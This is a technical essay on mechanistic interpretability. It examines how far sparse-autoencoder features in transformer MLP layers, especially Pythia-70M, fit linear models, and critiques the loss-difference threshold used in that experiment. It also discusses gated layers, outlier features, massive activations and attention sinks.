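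Interference from other active features can mask the nonlinear response to a single feature. A small simulation activated several features at once and measured how much a quadratic term improved the prediction of one feature's output. Spreading features over more neurons allowed a larger number of nearly perpendicular directions, but fewer features could be active before interference masked the nonlinear response. The thresholds were arbitrary, as the post acknowledges, and the simulation tested only whether the output grew in proportion to one input, not whether the effects of different features are additive.

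A nonlinear effect can be useful even when every input is small. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* shows that GELU can multiply:

x·y ≈ √(π/2)·(GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y))

For x = y = 0.1, the right side is 0.0099, close to the product of 0.01. The linear parts cancel in the subtraction, leaving the small effect of GELU's curvature, which later weights can scale up. An output feature built from such a combination would be computed nonlinearly even though each neuron stays in a nearly linear part of its range.

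### Strengthening and weakening existing features

Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, so if a linear probe can read a feature after a linear map, another linear probe could already read it before the map. *Some additional SAE thoughts* uses this to explain why transformers need MLP layers. It also raises the question of what a layer would gain from computing features linearly.

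The MLP may change the strength of existing features. Suppose the residual stream contains a feature with direction d and activation f. If the MLP writes 0.5·f·d, the stream after the layer contains 1.5·f·d. If it writes −f·d, it cancels the feature. In both cases, the SAE on the MLP's output could find a feature whose activation is proportional to f, although in the second case the feature's direction would be −d. The MLP has added no new information, but a later layer with a threshold may respond differently.

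*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) looked for neurons that strengthen or weaken a direction they read. It compared the directions each neuron reads with the direction it writes in 12 models, and counted two directions as related if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons wrote to a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reached 50%. Across the models, strengthening dominated in the early-middle layers, while the last few layers tended more towards weakening.

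Many of these neurons would not produce linearly computed features. The models are gated, so each neuron multiplies its readings of two directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, more than 80% of the neurons that write to a direction they read strengthen it only if a second direction, the gate, is also present. The factor by which such a neuron strengthens a feature changes from token to token. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two directions often detect the same concept in different ways. When they do, the neuron's output grows roughly with the square of the concept's strength.

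They also found that the neurons' read and write directions almost never matched exactly, and concluded that the neurons add related information, for example by reading "Ireland" and writing "Dublin". The results don't carry over directly to older designs. Earlier work on GPT-2, which like Pythia uses plain GELU, found the weakening neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

There is less evidence about SAE features. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compared the directions of features in Gemma 2 2B, a model with gated MLPs. For each feature of the stream after a layer, they looked for the most similar feature in the stream before the layer and in the MLP's output. A good match with both suggested that the MLP had processed an existing feature, while a match with the MLP's output alone suggested a new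 one. These apparently new features became rarer after layer 18.

Removing matched features from the model's vectors tested whether the matches were causal. Removing a feature's only active match lowered the feature's activation more than removing one of several active matches. This is consistent with the idea that an MLP can reinforce a feature that the residual stream also carries past it. But the comparison starts from features of the stream after the layer, so it doesn't measure what share of MLP output features match an input feature. A match in direction also doesn't show whether the MLP strengthens the feature by the same factor on every token.

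*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), a study that replaces part of the MLP computation with linear maps, mentions another reason transformers can look linear. If the MLP's output is small compared with the residual stream x, x + MLP(x) is close to x, however nonlinear the MLP is. This can explain why whole blocks appear nearly linear, but it can't explain linearly computed output features, because those come from the MLP's output alone.

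### Gated and bilinear layers

Newer models have less of this built-in linearity. A gated layer without constants has the form

MLP(x) = W2·(σ(Wg·x) ⊙ (Wv·x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In SwiGLU, which Llama uses, σ is Swish, a function with a shape similar to GELU. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, studied the simpler case without σ, the bilinear layer.

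Near x = 0, Swish(z) is about z/2, so each SwiGLU neuron computes about half the product of two weighted sums, and halving x divides the output by about four. Mijoski and Karbevski proved that SwiGLU layers and the similar GeGLU layers used in Gemma have no linear part at x = 0 if they have no constants, whatever their weights. Real inputs don't come near x = 0, because layer normalisation gives them a roughly constant length, but these layers still lack the guaranteed linear term ½·W2·W1.

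A gated neuron can still be nearly linear over the inputs that it actually receives. Suppose a bilinear neuron multiplies two independent normal variables, a with mean p and b with mean q, both with variance 1. Writing α for a − p and β for b − q gives

a·b = p·q + q·α + p·β + α·β

A linear fit can capture everything except α·β, so it explains (p² + q²)/(p² + q² + 1) of the variance. This is 0% when both means are 0, 67% when both are 1, and 89% when both are 2. Applying Swish to a raises the 0% to about 12%, because Swish is positive on average and the product therefore includes a small linear contribution from b. For a ReLU neuron with a centred input, a linear fit explains 73% of the variance.

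The calculation assumes that a and b are independent. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two directions a neuron reads are usually close to perpendicular, which makes independence plausible, but a and b can still be correlated in real text if both detect the same concept. The percentages show how the two designs differ under simple conditions and are not estimates for any trained model.

Bilinear layers also make it possible to see what replaces linear computation. Sharkey showed that in such a layer each output feature is a sum of pairwise interactions between input features:

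g = Σ wjk·fj·fk

over all pairs j and k, before the SAE applies its own threshold. In a standard MLP, by contrast, all the input features can interact with one another through the activation function, and Sharkey found no comparable way to separate their contributions.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) calculated these interactions directly from the weights of trained language models. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they examined an output feature that fires on negations, which they called "not-good". Its strongest interactions paired a feature for words such as "not" with a feature for negative sentiment. Neither input feature had much effect alone, so the output feature resembled a logical AND.

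Rewriting the interactions as a weighted sum of squares simplifies them. Each square is the square of one weighted sum of the inputs. A product needs two squares, since a·b = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². For "not-good", one positive and one negative square stood out, and together they had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. In three language models, two squares gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, counting only tokens on which the feature was active. These features have a simple description even though they are not weighted sums of the input features.

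According to Sharkey, earlier experiments with models of about 120 million parameters found that bilinear layers performed at least as well as ReLU and GELU layers of the same size, and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Bilinear layers are still nonlinear, because removing the activation function from a gated layer leaves the multiplication, and a bilinear neuron with centred, independent inputs has no linear part. Their success is therefore not a reason to expect linear approximations to work well, although *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* treats it as one.

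Constants can give a bilinear layer linear terms. Pearce and colleagues include constants by appending an entry that is always 1 to the input vector. Each pairing of a feature with this entry contributes a linear term, such as 3·f1·1. Without constants, a bilinear layer can compute a feature linearly only if one member of each important pair of input features stays nearly the same whenever the other is active.

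## How many features in Pythia-70M fit a linear model?

Logan Riggs, Sam Mitchell and Adam Kaufman published the Pythia-70M experiment in December 2023, in the blog post *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*. SAEs use gradient descent to find features, and the researchers wanted to find the connections between features the same way. Ideally, each output feature would be described by a short formula such as 0.8 × (a "however" feature) + 0.6 × (a "but" feature). They didn't expect an MLP layer to be entirely linear, so they first tested how complicated a connector had to be to predict the output features well.

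### Four connectors

The experiment used a version of Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated text. Jannik Brinkmann trained the SAEs on the activations before and after each MLP. The post covers layers 1 to 5. Pythia-70M has six layers, so the numbering presumably starts at 0 and the experiment left out the first layer.

For each layer, Riggs and colleagues trained four connectors to predict the output feature activations g at a token from the input feature activations f at the same token:

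| Connector | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | W·f |
| Linear with ReLU | ReLU(W·f) |
| MLP | W2·ReLU(W1·f) |
| MLP with outer ReLU | ReLU(W2·ReLU(W1·f)) |

The matrix W has one weight for each pair of input and output features. One input feature in the post is numbered 3021, so the input dictionary has more than 3,000 entries. If the output dictionary is about as large, W has over 9 million weights.

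The real path from f to g is ReLU(B·GELU(A·f + b1) + k). The MLP connector with an outer ReLU has the same form, except that it uses ReLU instead of GELU and omits the constants b1 and k. Riggs and colleagues tried adding constants but left them out because they did not improve the loss.

The training losses fell into two clusters in every layer. The linear and MLP connectors each did about as well with an outer ReLU as without one. An outer ReLU helps only on tokens where the prediction would otherwise be negative, so this suggests that such tokens added little to the average error. The hidden layer mattered more because it lets the effect of one input feature depend on another. Riggs and colleagues kept the simpler connector from each cluster for the rest of the analysis.

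### The share of features below the threshold

The MLP connector had the lower average loss, but an average over thousands of features can hide large differences between them. Riggs and colleagues therefore calculated each output feature's loss difference by subtracting the MLP connector's squared error from the linear connector's, after normalisation by layer. They counted a feature as linear if its loss difference was below 0.001.

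| Layer | Share of features below 0.001 | Largest loss difference of any feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.1401 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.3370 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.0456 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0529 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.5555 |

For some features the difference was even negative, meaning that the linear connector did better. The authors attributed these very small values to noise.

Layer 5 has the highest share of features below the threshold, yet it was also one of two layers, with layer 2, where the linear connector did much worse on average. Larger MLP outputs explain part of the high loss in layer 5. The output vectors there have a length of about 52, compared with 13 in layer 4, and making all values four times larger makes squared errors 16 times larger. The post reports losses of 0.059 and 0.0038 for the two layers, a ratio of about 16. But scale affects both connectors equally, so it can't explain why the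 linear connector fell further behind in relative terms.

A few extreme features can explain the large average gaps in layers 2 and 5, which also have the largest single loss differences in the table. The share depends only on how many features exceed the threshold, while the average also depends on how far they exceed it. In layer 5, the largest loss difference is 1.5555 and the next largest is 0.0116. That one feature adds as much to the total as 1,555 features exactly at the threshold would.

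The normalisation might also favour layer 5. The post doesn't give an exact formula for each feature's normalised loss, but it describes dividing the training loss by the squared length of the MLP's output. If the loss differences are scaled the same way, a threshold of 0.001 allows about 16 times as much raw error in layer 5 as in layer 4, and roughly 170 times as much as in layer 1, where the length is only 4. This is reasonable if all features' activations grow in proportion to that length. But if a few features with very large activations account for most of the length, dividing by it also shrinks the errors of all the other features, and more of them pass. Some of the rise from 78% to 99.1% could come from this.

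### Short formulas need sparse weights

The linear connector behind these percentages could use every input feature. A sum with 3,000 small weights would count as linear, but nobody could read it as an explanation. To get shorter formulas, Riggs and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the weights:

loss = squared error + α·(sum of the absolute values of the weights)

They tried six values of α between 10⁻⁷ and 100. The best compromise between error and sparsity was near 0.001, and they chose 0.0008 to keep the error a little lower. They then trained a sparse linear connector on only the features that had passed the threshold. The post's examples of readable formulas come from this connector.

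The post does not report how many features the sparse connector fits as well as the unrestricted one. That number could be much lower. According to *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a later post about training SAEs to have few connections from the start, a feature in a standard SAE typically depends slightly on many earlier features, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect. An output feature could therefore be very close to a weighted sum of earlier features even if no sum of only a few of them fits it well.

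### How a nonlinear feature can pass

The authors call their threshold "sort of arbitrary". The larger problem is that they apply it to an error averaged over all tokens, and most features are inactive on most tokens.

A linear connector can always set all the weights for an output feature to zero, so that it predicts zero on every token. Its squared error is then the average of g². A well-trained linear connector does at least this well, and the MLP connector's error can't be negative, which gives

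loss difference ≤ linear connector's error ≤ average of g²

Suppose an output feature is active on one token in 1,000, with a normalised activation of 0.5. The average of g² is then 0.5²/1,000 = 0.00025, a quarter of the threshold. This feature passes no matter how the MLP computes it, even if the linear connector never predicts that it is active.

In general, a feature passes automatically if the share of tokens on which it is active, multiplied by its average squared activation on those tokens, is below 0.001:

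| Normalised activation when active | Passes automatically if active on fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 token in 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 token in 250 |
| 1 | 1 token in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 token in 9,000 |

The post mentions roughly 20 active features per token. In a dictionary of 3,000 features, the average feature would then be active on one token in 150, and it would pass automatically if its normalised activation were below 0.39. The post doesn't give the normalised activations, so we can't tell how many features pass this way.

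Dead features, which never activate, are an extreme case. Both connectors can predict their constant zero activation without error, so the loss difference is zero. If half the output features in layer 1 were dead, a share of 78% would mean that only 56% of the live ones had passed. The post does not report how many features in the MLP dictionaries were dead, but it notes that one of the SAEs trained on attention outputs had mostly dead features.

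### The MLP connector is not the MLP

There is a good reason to subtract one connector's error from the other's. Because the first SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, no function of the input features can predict g perfectly. Both connectors have this unavoidable error, and it cancels in the subtraction:

loss difference = (linear connector's avoidable error) − (MLP connector's avoidable error)

Here a connector's avoidable error is the average squared distance between its prediction and the best prediction that any function of f could make. If the linear and MLP connectors have similar errors, the linear connector may be close to that best prediction, or both may miss it by about the same amount. For example, a feature passes easily if the linear connector's error is 0.0100 and the MLP connector's is 0.0098, although neither connector may have captured how the layer computes the feature.

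Leaving out the constants weakens the MLP connector when only one input feature f is involved. Because f is never negative, W2·ReLU(W1·f) is then always a fixed multiple of f. Suppose f takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often and the output is f², so 1, 4 and 9. The best straight line through zero has a slope of about 2.57 and a mean squared error of about 1.8. The MLP connector can't do any better, so the loss difference is zero and this nonlinear feature counts as linear.

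Real data are less extreme, since other features are active at the same time and a feature that is always active could serve as a constant. The paper also reports that constants didn't reduce the loss, which suggests the problem isn't widespread. But a few features with very large errors can dominate that loss, so this result is weak evidence about the rest.

The negative loss differences are another sign that the MLP connector was not always the best possible. If its hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are input features, it can reproduce any linear connector exactly. Each hidden neuron copies one input feature, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is never negative, and W2 then applies the linear connector's weights. A fully trained MLP connector of this size would therefore never have a higher training error than the linear one. In practice, a smaller hidden layer increased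 the error, so a larger one might have lowered it further and increased some loss differences.

Since Pythia-70M is an open model, a researcher could, instead of training an MLP connector, pass the input features through the first SAE's decoder, the model's own MLP and the second SAE's encoder. Comparing the outputs with the actual activations would show how much the first SAE's reconstruction error matters. Comparing the outputs with the linear connector's predictions would show how much the layer itself differs from a weighted sum.

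### Measures that take rare features into account

The variance explained by a prediction does not depend on the scale of the activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. If all activations double, both errors become four times larger and the result stays the same. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper on SAEs for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, also normalises its reconstruction errors by the error of always predicting the mean.

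For an example, suppose an output feature is active on one token in 1,000, with an activation of 0.4 on half of those tokens and 0.6 on the other half. Three possible predictions compare as follows:

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Variance explained, all tokens | Variance explained, active tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.00026 | −0.1% | −2,500% |
| 0.5 when active, otherwise 0 | 0.00001 | 96% | 0% |
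| Exact activation | 0 | 100% | 100% |

All three predictions have errors far below 0.001. The variance explained over all tokens distinguishes the useless prediction from the other two. Only the last column distinguishes a connector that predicts when the feature is active from one that also predicts how active it is.

The last column is not enough on its own, however, because a connector could predict the right activation whenever the feature is active and also predict it on thousands of tokens where the feature is absent. A good test would therefore report, for each live feature, how often it is active and the variance explained on all tokens and on active tokens. If a feature always has the same activation when it is active, its variance on active tokens is zero, so the squared error there has to be compared with the squared activation instead.

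Riggs and colleagues suggested choosing a better threshold by adding increasing amounts of noise to a layer's activations, observing when the language model's predictions start to get noticeably worse, and setting the threshold below that level. This would base the threshold on its effect on the model's predictions. But small errors in thousands of features can add up, so an error that is harmless in one feature might not be harmless in all of them at once. Errors from a connector can also be systematic, unlike random noise.

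### What readers of the post asked for

One commenter asked how sparse the SAEs and the linear connector were, and how well the language model predicted the next token when their outputs replaced its own activations. Sparsity matters because an SAE can reconstruct a vector more accurately by using many features at once, but this makes the description less useful. Next-token loss matters because a linear connector can have a small average error and still miss the rare features that the model relies on.

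To measure this for one layer, a researcher would compare the language model's loss with the original MLP output, with the SAE's reconstruction of it, with a version rebuilt from the linear connector's predictions, and with no MLP output. If the loss with the linear connector were close to the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and removing the MLP output raised the loss much more, the connector would have captured most of what the layer contributes through its SAE features.

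The same commenter suggested looking at individual texts on which the language model gives a wrong answer without the MLP's output. The layer is known to matter on these texts, so comparing the features the SAE finds with those the linear connector predicts would be informative.

Another request was to report how many tokens the losses were based on and whether those tokens were held out from training. With 3,000 input features, the linear connector has 3,000 weights for each output feature. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 is active 1,000 times in a million tokens, so the connector has more weights for that feature than positive examples and could fit coincidences in the data. The MLP connector has even more weights, so overfitting would probably increase the loss differences and make the features look less linear. But it would also make the linear weights unreliable as explanations.

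The post describes its curves as training loss and doesn't say whether any tokens were repeated. If each token was used only once, the training loss would be close to the loss on held-out data, because the error on each batch would be measured before the connector had trained on it. The post also gives no next-token losses for the connectors.

Even on held-out data, a low error would show only that a feature is linearly predictable, and the authors describe their work as correlational. Their percentages show how often a linear connector came close to an MLP connector on this measure, which does not directly give the share of features computed linearly.

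### The attention layers as a check on the method

In an appendix, Riggs and colleagues applied the same analysis to attention. They predicted the features of an attention layer's output from the residual stream features at the same position, and many of the output features seemed to fit a linear model. They advise ignoring layer 4, whose dictionary was mostly dead features. They also did not normalise the attention losses as they had the MLP losses.

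This result is strange because attention brings in information from other positions. With about 20 active features per token, an attention layer at the 200th token can draw on about 4,000 active features, but the connectors could use only the 20 or so at the current position. The paper infers that attention "isn't really doing attention for a lot of features".

That may be partly true. An attention layer can also read the current position, and its output is a weighted average of linear functions of the vectors at the positions it attends to. If it always gives the current position almost all the weight, its output is nearly linear in the vector there. The residual stream at the current position may also contain information that earlier attention layers copied from other positions.

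But the loss difference can produce the same result when neither explanation holds. Suppose an attention output feature has an activation of 1 on the 1% of tokens that follow a comma, and nothing at the current position indicates whether the previous token was a comma. Neither connector can predict the feature, so both have a squared error of about 0.01. The difference is about zero, so the feature counts as linear.

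The attention layers are therefore a useful test of the criterion. Many of their features should be impossible to predict from the current position, and a good measure should show this. The variance explained would show it, because it would be close to zero for the comma feature. The MLP experiment is less vulnerable to this problem, since an MLP layer reads only the current position. The problem can still arise when the information needed to predict an output feature is in the part of the stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

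### Related measurements since 2023

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, possibly because researchers now often use transcoders to study MLP layers. As Barez and colleagues explain, standard SAEs describe activations but not the nonlinear transformations that produce them. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a single layer of sparse features. This avoids having to connect two dictionaries, but it also doesn't show how many features in the second dictionary a linear connector could predict.

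Other studies have used regression or correlation to relate SAE features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression on pre-trained SAE features to find circuits, which are groups of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. The aim is to avoid intervening on large numbers of features, and the paper doesn't test what share of an MLP's features are linear.

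*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. A feature counted as passed through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a feature in the next layer. At that correlation, a linear fit from one feature explains at least 90% of the variance in the other. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so rare features don't pass automatically, as they can in the Pythia-70M test.

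By this stricter standard, more than half the features at each layer had no close counterpart in the neighbouring layer, rising to 80% in later layers. These features could still be weighted sums of several others. The comparison also covers whole blocks, in which the residual stream can carry a feature forward without the MLP. The result therefore doesn't contradict the higher percentages for Pythia-70M, but it shows how much the answer depends on the criterion.

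Rare features are still hard to study, even with a better measure. Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation may be spurious if two features are active together on fewer than about ten tokens. They also found that the correlation between two features was only weakly related to the causal effect of one on the other.

The closest recent measurement is in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), which fitted a linear map between adjacent layers in eight language models. It used 100,000 tokens to fit the weights, 10,000 to choose the strength of a penalty on them, and another 10,000 for testing. For ordinary SAEs, the map explained 29% to 32% of the variance in Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

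These percentages are much lower than those for Pythia-70M, but they measure something else. The maps connect the residual stream before and after whole layers, so they must account for attention as well as the MLP. They also predict pre-activations, the encoder's values before it sets most of them to zero. Kaneko and colleagues chose pre-activations because standard measures become unreliable when most entries are zero, a problem that also affects the threshold of 0.001. Pre-activations are linear functions of the stream vector, so the regression leaves out the SAEs' nonlinearity and cannot test whether the final feature activations are weighted sums.

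The choice of dictionary also made a large difference. Kaneko and colleagues developed a method that trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. In the three GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, it raised the variance explained from about 30% to between 53% and 60% without changing the language models. A replication on Pythia-70M should therefore use more than one pair of dictionaries. It could start with existing SAEs, which have 32,768 features each and cover the model's residual stream and the output of each MLP layer.

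## Which features fit a linear model, and which do not?

The short formulas in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* come from the sparse linear connector, which Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman trained with an L1 penalty of 0.0008 on the weights.

An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. Suppose a single input feature f predicts an output feature, and the ideal weight w* is positive. If the loss is the average squared error plus α·|w|, the best weight is

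w = w* − α/(2·E[f²])

or zero if this is negative. E[f²] is the average of f² over all tokens, so the shrinkage depends on how often and how strongly f is active. In one of the post's examples, a feature for the word "former" has an activation of 9.4. If it fired this strongly on one token in 10,000, E[f²] would be 0.0088 and the penalty would lower the weight by 0.045. With an activation of 1 at the same frequency, the reduction would be 4, enough to delete almost any connection. The normalisation of the loss changes the exact numbers, but the formulas still favour input features that are frequent or strong.

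### Former, old and young

The weighted OR of "former", "old" and "young" is output feature 30 in layer 1. Its formula is

g = 0.26·f(former) + 0.23·f(old) + 0.10·f(young)

Each input feature fires on the word in brackets. Riggs and colleagues note that the output feature is about half as active on "young" as on the other two words, roughly as the weights predict. Balcells and colleagues also describe some features in GPT-2 small as quasi-boolean combinations of features in the previous layer, so the pattern occurs in at least one model besides Pythia-70M.

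The language model does use the "former" feature. In one text, removing it lowered the model's logit for "Soviet" (the raw score for that next token) by 5.5. This doesn't show that the effect passes through output feature 30, since later layers can also read "former" directly from the stream.

The example is weak evidence of linearity because the three words never share a token, so only the response to each word alone can test it. If the "former" feature doubles from 4.7 to 9.4, a weighted sum would double the output from 1.2 to 2.4, whereas a strict OR would leave it unchanged.

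### "Said" without a quotation

Output feature 505, also in layer 1, has a negative weight:

g = 0.68·f(said) − 0.21·f(said after a quotation)

Riggs and colleagues removed tokens from the context to find out what the second input responds to. Removing the quotation marks reduced its activation on "says" from 5.1 to zero. The output feature fires on words like "said" when no quotation comes before them, and Riggs and colleagues describe it as A AND NOT B.

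For features that are either 0 or 1, subtraction computes this exactly, provided that B never occurs without A:

| A | B | A AND NOT B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row can't occur if every "said" after a quotation also activates the general "said" feature. In the paper's analogy, this is like taking the yellow fruits away from all fruits. Output feature 505 is a better test of linearity than output feature 30 because both of its inputs can be active on the same token.

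However, the actual weights remove only part of the signal. If both inputs have an activation of 5, the formula gives 3.4 − 1.05 = 2.35, which is 69% of its value without a quotation. The result reaches zero only when the second activation is about 3.2 times the first. In the "says" example, the second activation is 5.1, which subtracts 1.07. This cancels the general "said" feature only if that feature's activation is 1.6 or below.

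The general feature may well be weak after a quotation. According to the post, almost all of the examples on which it fires strongly have no quotation before them. If so, this input feature already contains most of the AND NOT, and the subtraction only removes the activation that remains after a quotation. The L1 penalty may also have shrunk the negative weight.

A threshold could remove the rest of the signal. The SAE's encoder can supply one, but the sparse linear connector can't. Writing a and b for the two inputs, the formula might become

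g = ReLU(0.68·a − 0.21·b − 2.5)

For a = 5, this gives 0.9 when b = 0 and zero when b = 5. But it gives zero for every "said" with a below 3.7, and if b equals a whenever "said" follows a quotation, it gives a positive value in those cases when a is above 5.3. Changing the constant moves both limits but keeps their ratio at 1.45. A threshold therefore produces a clean AND NOT only if the general "said" feature has nearly the same strength whenever it is active.

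### The largest loss differences

Riggs and colleagues also looked at the five features in each layer for which the linear connector did worst relative to the MLP connector. Many were outlier features, which have very large activations and fire mostly on a text's first tokens and first delimiter, such as a period or a line break.

| Layer | Five largest loss differences | Outlier features among them |
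|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1401, 0.0860, 0.0159, 0.0150, 0.0125 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3370, 0.3324, 0.2910, 0.1682, 0.1069 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0456, 0.0163, 0.0122, 0.0101, 0.0069 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0529, 0.0134, 0.0106, 0.0106, 0.0099 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5555, 0.0116, 0.0052, 0.0040, 0.0038 | unclear |

In layer 5, all five features had very high activations. The paper describes the worst-fitting one as strange even for an outlier feature, while the other four fired mostly on unusual tokens. It adds that the last layer of a language model is often odd in other ways too.

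The post concludes that the nonlinearly computed features "are these outlier dimension features". The table supports only a weaker claim, because only 10 of the 20 worst features in layers 1 to 4 are outlier features. Many more features failed the threshold than the table lists. In layer 1, 22% failed, which would be about 660 in a dictionary of 3,000, and the post describes five.

The ranking also favours features with large activations. If an outlier feature has an activation of 50 and the linear connector predicts 49.5, the squared error is 0.25. Predicting 0 for an ordinary feature with an activation of 0.5 gives the same squared error. Some outlier features may therefore rank high because their activations are large, even if the linear connector predicts them to within a few percent.

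### Inside the MLP connector

The MLP connector can fit these features better than the linear one, so its weights might show how the language model computes them. In layer 4, the output feature with the largest loss difference had 112 weights above 0.1 from the connector's hidden neurons, while the median feature had 9. The feature may depend on an unusually complicated combination of neurons, or it may have larger activations, which need larger weights. If a feature's activations were ten times as large, its weights would be too, and every weight between 0.01 and 0.1 would pass the cutoff.

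If each hidden neuron had a clear meaning, a short formula in terms of these neurons could still explain a nonlinear feature. Riggs and colleagues examined 30 hidden neurons in layer 3. They classified eight as related to outliers, eight as polysemantic and eleven as practically dead, and found only one with a single clear meaning. But in layer 1, about 80% of the hidden neurons had a single meaning.

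They then added a penalty on the hidden activations, which made the connector resemble an SAE between two SAEs. In layer 1, about 25 of roughly 3,000 hidden neurons were active at each token. The penalty also reduced the number of neurons that responded to outlier tokens. In layers 3 to 5, all of the 30 most active hidden neurons did so in the original connector, compared with 10% in the new one.

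The penalty on hidden activations can explain this reduction, because merging neurons that always fire together lowers the penalty. Suppose ten hidden neurons each have an activation of 5 on the first token and a weight of 0.1 to an outlier feature. Together they contribute 5 to that feature. One neuron with an activation of 5 and a weight of 1 contributes the same amount, but the penalty is a tenth as large.

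The remaining neurons were not clearly easier to interpret. The suspected cause was the missing constants. Without a negative constant, a neuron with positive weights fires whenever any of its inputs is active.

### How MLP layers create massive activations

The post does not explain why outlier features exist. The most likely explanation is that the SAE needs such strong features to reconstruct massive activations, which are extreme values that researchers have found in individual entries of the residual stream vector. Massive activations occur on the same kinds of tokens as the outlier features. This explanation is an inference, because the post does not examine individual entries of the stream.

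In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in Llama 2 7B to an early MLP layer, which adds values in the thousands to a few entries of the residual stream. Later layers add far less to these entries, so the values persist until an MLP layer near the end cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

Llama's MLP is gated, so each hidden neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In the neurons responsible for the extreme values, the two readings use nearly the same direction, and the activation function passes its input on almost unchanged. The product is therefore approximately a square. For an affected entry of the output,

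output ≈ λ·(s·x)²

where x is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction that the affected entries share, and λ is a large constant. A token whose vector points ten times as strongly along s receives an output a hundred times as large. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so the layer leaves the corresponding entries nearly unchanged.

The vectors of first tokens point along s because of attention. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention there is a fixed linear map. Sun and colleagues found that this map turns almost any word's vector towards s. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and line breaks can also produce them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

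Pythia's MLP has no gate, so it can't work in exactly this way. To see how much the design matters, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied the MLP layer:

| MLP layer | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Gated (SwiGLU) | 3,818 |
| Standard with GELU | 3,369 |
| One linear map | 688 |
| Replaced by more attention | 637 |

Massive activations appeared in every version, so they don't require a nonlinear MLP. They built up gradually over several layers in the linear and attention-only designs, while the gated and GELU designs could produce them in a single layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes them as emerging abruptly within one layer.

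Direct evidence comes from the Pythia family, though mostly from its larger models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that in Pythia-410M the jump occurs at layer 5 for every input. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, 2025) found that massive activations in Pythia models follow a predictable curve during training.

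*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the gap between the largest entry and the median one grew with model size. An older definition requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, so it misses small models that show the same pattern at lower values. Three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds had none of their top three entries in common, so which entries become massive depends largely on chance during training.

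These findings suggest why a linear connector might fail on outlier features. Before the layer that creates the massive activations, the vectors of different first tokens differ, but afterwards they are nearly identical. The layer has to produce almost the same large output for thousands of different words when they come first, and no such output when they appear elsewhere. A linear connector can do this with one weight if the first SAE has a feature that fires with constant strength on first tokens, but if the signal is a small component spread over many features, the layer has to amplify it nonlinearly.

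The loss differences in Pythia-70M are consistent with such a process. Four of the five worst features in layer 2 were outlier features, so the massive activations may arise there. The outputs of layer 5, the last layer, may be unusually large partly because they cancel these activations. Measuring the stream's entries on first tokens, before and after each layer, would test both guesses.

### What attention sinks do

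Massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention layer is made up of several heads, and each head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, the head can put most of its weight on a sink, and it has almost no effect if it copies almost nothing from there.

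The 2025 paper *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. On other tokens, the attention sink at the start of the text lets the head do almost nothing.

Layer normalisation makes a token with massive activations a convenient sink. Llama's version divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It turns two rather different vectors into nearly the same one if both contain the same extreme value:

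(1000, 3, −2, 1) → (2.000, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002)

(1000, −4, 5, 2) → (2.000, −0.008, 0.010, 0.004)

The attention heads therefore receive almost the same vector from every such token, and can learn to attend to it by default.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the MLP's causal role in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP layer's output at the first token only. The massive activation no longer formed, and the share of heads using the first token as a sink dropped from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia-410M, massive activations develop in more than one stage, so removing one layer's output had only a partial effect.

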